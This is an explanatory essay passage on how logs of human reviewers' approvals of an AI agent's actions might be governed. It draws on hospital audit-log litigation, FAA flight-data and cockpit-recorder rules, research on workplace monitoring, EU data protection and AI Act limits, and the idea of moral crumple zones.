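Hospitals keep logs of who opened a patient's record. These logs are not normally part of the patient's legal medical record, but US courts can order hospitals to hand them over before a trial, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025). In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient developed gangrene after foot surgery and lost the foot. The court ordered the hospital to produce its log for the period just after the operation. The patient won, though it is unclear how much the log contributed.

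*Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* is closer to the supplier payment example. The plaintiff wanted to know whether the senior doctor in an emergency department had reviewed a patient's records before the hospital sent the patient home, and the court granted access to the log. But Tewfik and colleagues point out that no US statute or precedent settles how much of a large electronic record a doctor has to read. A log can therefore show that a doctor didn't open a document without showing that the doctor should have opened it.

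Logs can also clear people. *Caution*, an article for hospital risk managers, describes a case in which a doctor seemed to have added to a patient's chart two days after receiving notice of a lawsuit. The log showed when the doctor had actually entered the information. The plaintiff didn't accept this, so the defence needed a representative of the software company to testify about how the system worked. The lawsuit was dismissed, but only after much time and expense. In *Audit Trail ‘Meta Data’ Leaves Tell-Tale Signs in Medical Malpractice Actions*, the lawyer Berman (2019) writes that a log can be the "silver bullet" for either side.

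The prospect of a lawsuit could change how doctors use records. A doctor who only looked at a record and wrote nothing may now have to testify, according to a lawyers' article on LexBlog. This gives doctors a reason not to open a colleague's case, even when a second opinion might help. It could also lead them to open every document so that the log looks complete. Tewfik and colleagues don't report measuring either effect.

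Anaesthetists faced a similar change when software began to record patients' vital signs automatically. On paper, they had often written smooth blood pressure readings, known as "train tracks", although real readings go up and down. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation worried that lawyers would blame bad outcomes on these normal variations, but it also argued that automatic records could help doctors refute claims of negligence. Reviewers of an agent's actions have the same problem, because few outsiders know what a normal review looks like. A court may think a 48-second review was careless if it doesn't know how long good reviewers usually take.

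### The bargain over flight data

The US programmes for analysing routine flight data were voluntary in the late 1990s, and airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote protections into its regulations. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) did so on these terms:

- The FAA does not use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.
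- The airline keeps the data on individual flights and sends the FAA only statistics from many flights, such as average descent rates by aircraft type and airport.
- The airline has to correct safety problems it finds and tell the FAA about each correction. If it fails to act, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and data collected after that lose the protection.

Airlines also usually remove crew names from the data. A "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' union, can still link a flight to its crew and ask them what happened. A company could do the same by letting someone outside the payments team contact a reviewer about an odd approval without naming the reviewer to their manager.

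The rule restricts what the FAA does with the data, but it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its pilots. That limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a union agreement. A 2022 FAA order protects flight data from public disclosure once the agency receives it, but AVweb's *FOQA* also lists civil lawsuits among the reasons for resistance to these programmes.

The limits on using cockpit voice recordings have a similar gap. The FAA's 2026 rule extends the recording time in newly built aircraft from 2 hours to 25. Thirty-seven commenters raised concerns about privacy, and some feared pilots would speak less openly to each other. The FAA replied that it may not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and that the value for investigations outweighs the privacy concerns. But it also said it has no control over how airlines use a recording once they get the recorder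 back.

### The dispute over cockpit cameras

Accident investigators in the US have asked for cameras in airliner cockpits since 2000. As of August 2024, the FAA had not required any, according to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*. After a cargo jet crashed near Houston in 2019, investigators could not determine from the voice and data recorders some of the captain's actions or what the displays were showing, Air Freight News reports.

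The crash of Air India flight 171 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, revived the debate over cockpit video. A preliminary report raised the question of whether one of the pilots had cut off fuel to the engines. A camera might have shown whether either pilot touched the fuel switches. Willie Walsh, a former pilot and the head of the International Air Transport Association, said there was a strong argument for cockpit video (Reuters' *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders*). At the end of November 2026, the investigation was still open, and an Indian pilots' federation was asking investigators to consider an electrical fault the same aircraft had in 2022.

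US pilots' unions say that existing recorders already provide enough information, and that cameras would invade pilots' privacy. They also fear that airlines could use the footage to discipline pilots, or that someone could leak a video of a pilot's death. The international pilots' federation doubts that anyone could guarantee confidentiality. An FAA advisory committee shared this concern. Its *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) gives examples of voice recordings that reached the media despite international protections, including one from the 2015 Germanwings crash.

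The committee opposed a camera requirement for airliners. It was not neutral, since the airlines' association and the largest pilots' union supplied its two industry co-chairs, but some of its arguments don't depend on who made them. For example, a video of a pilot's foot on a moving rudder pedal cannot show whether the foot is pushing the pedal or just following it. Gaze recordings have the same weakness.

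The committee would record what the cockpit displays show and which switches the pilots press, instead of filming the crew. The equivalent for an approval screen is a display snapshot and an interaction log, without an eye tracker. The committee did recommend cameras for helicopters in charter and similar services. In a 2023 helicopter crash in Australia, video showed that the pilot had spent much of the flight using a phone, eating and drinking, which a log of switch presses alone would probably have missed.

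### How monitoring affects workers

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined many earlier studies and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance on average. Monitoring did increase stress, and workers had better attitudes when it was more open and less invasive. These averages cover very different jobs and kinds of monitoring, so they don't show how an approval log would affect reviewers.

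Monitoring may even encourage rule-breaking. In an experiment in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues gave people a chance to cheat, and those who believed they were being monitored cheated more. The researchers think monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on an experimental task is quite different from approving a payment without reading it, but a company shouldn't assume that more monitoring will lead to more honest reviews.

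A company can test how detailed logging affects its own reviewers. It could introduce the logging for a randomly chosen half of them, plant the same errors in the work both groups review, and compare the groups' detection rates, stress and staff turnover after a few months.

### What EU law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an interaction log is personal data if the company can link it to a reviewer. The company needs a legal basis for collecting the log, must tell reviewers its purpose, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a good basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Stricter rules apply to health data and to biometric data used to identify people.

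The EU's AI Act adds a ban, in force since February 2025, on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban (2025) discuss software that tracks students' eyes during online exams. The ban doesn't cover software that records only where students look, but it does if the software also detects emotions such as anxiety. The same distinction presumably applies to reviewers:

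| Data | Data protection law | Ban on inferring emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reviewer's eyes rested | Personal data, so the company must show that it needs them | Doesn't apply to position alone |
| Pupil size, as a measure of mental effort | Personal data, and possibly health data | Unclear, because effort is not obviously an emotion |
| Heartbeat, as a sign of anxiety | Probably health data, which the company usually may not use | Probably applies |

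The AI Act's introductory text says that physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, and gives the example of detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Software that warns a tired reviewer to take a break might therefore be legal under the Act, though the company would still have to comply with data protection law. But the Commission's guidelines say that employers can't use the safety exception for general monitoring of stress. A European employer would need careful legal advice before using a tool like iReview, which combines gaze with pupil and heart data.

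The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Software that uses AI to score reviewers from their clicks would probably be included, even without an eye tracker. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that usually flew itself. Much of the public discussion focused on their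 mistakes.

Someone who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position. The company chose the agent, designed the screen and set the workload, but the reviewer's name is on the approval. Contracts can also shift responsibility. Tewfik and colleagues note that many contracts for hospital record software include a "hold harmless" clause, which often leaves the buyer or user responsible for harm regardless of the cause. But US law can also hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence, so the reviewer does not always pay.

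Defenders of detailed records reply that a bare approval is worse for the reviewer, because it contains nothing that could clear them. Suppose the company sent the reviewer 240 payments during an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each, and a careful review takes five. A snapshot might also show that the screen never displayed the change request. With these records, the reviewer can show that the company made a proper review impossible.

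This defence works only if the log covers the company's choices as well as the reviewer's clicks. It should include the length of the queue, any deadline, and requests for evidence or more time that the company refused. The reviewer also needs access to these records. If only the company can search them, it can disclose the 48 seconds without mentioning the 240 payments.

### Choosing who sees what, and for how long

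A company has to make at least four decisions about its log:

| Decision | More protection for reviewers | More information for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Delete clicks and times after a few months | Keep them as long as the payment records |
| Access | A gatekeeper decides when to reveal a name | Managers can search every reviewer's records |
| Level of detail | Report results for the whole team | Report results for each reviewer |
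| Discipline | Only for deliberate falsification | For any review that looks poor |

Deleting records early protects privacy but can destroy evidence that would help the reviewer. The FAA extended voice recordings to 25 hours partly because recorders had overwritten important evidence before anyone reported an incident. The US health department's inspector general wanted hospitals to keep their logs as long as the clinical records, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Emerging EHR Risks* (2014). A company could keep the signed decision and the snapshot for years but delete the click records after six months, unless someone disputes the payment first. In the supplier case, the fraud came to light after a month, so the click records would still exist.

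The company also has to be able to retrieve the records. In *Miller v. Sauberman*, the defendant estimated that producing the log data for one patient's record would cost $250,000, and the court ordered it to produce the data anyway. A right to see the log may be of little use to a reviewer who has to pay an expert to extract the data.

Team averages are enough for many purposes, such as finding out whether reviewers open the change request. If hardly anyone does, the company can fix the screen or the workload without knowing names. In a small team, however, an average may reveal one person's figure. If three reviewers average 60% coverage and a manager knows that two of them have 80% each, the manager can work out that the third has 20%.

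Discipline is the hardest of the four. Punishing reviewers for every weak record would give them a strong motive to record checks they didn't do, but complete immunity would protect someone who invents phone calls to suppliers. Aviation's exception for deliberate acts is a reasonable starting point, but a reviewer with two minutes per payment may also deliberately leave documents unopened because there is no other way to finish. The company could therefore promise not to punish skipped checks until it has examined the workload and the screen, while treating false statements about checks as misconduct.

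Such a promise can't keep the records out of court. In a case about a child who died after brain surgery, a federal court in Illinois held that the legal privilege for peer review, the confidential process in which doctors assess each other's work, does not cover hospital logs (Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *Is Metadata Privileged?*). A company that tells reviewers it will use records of their clicks only to improve the process should also tell them that a court may order it to hand those records over.
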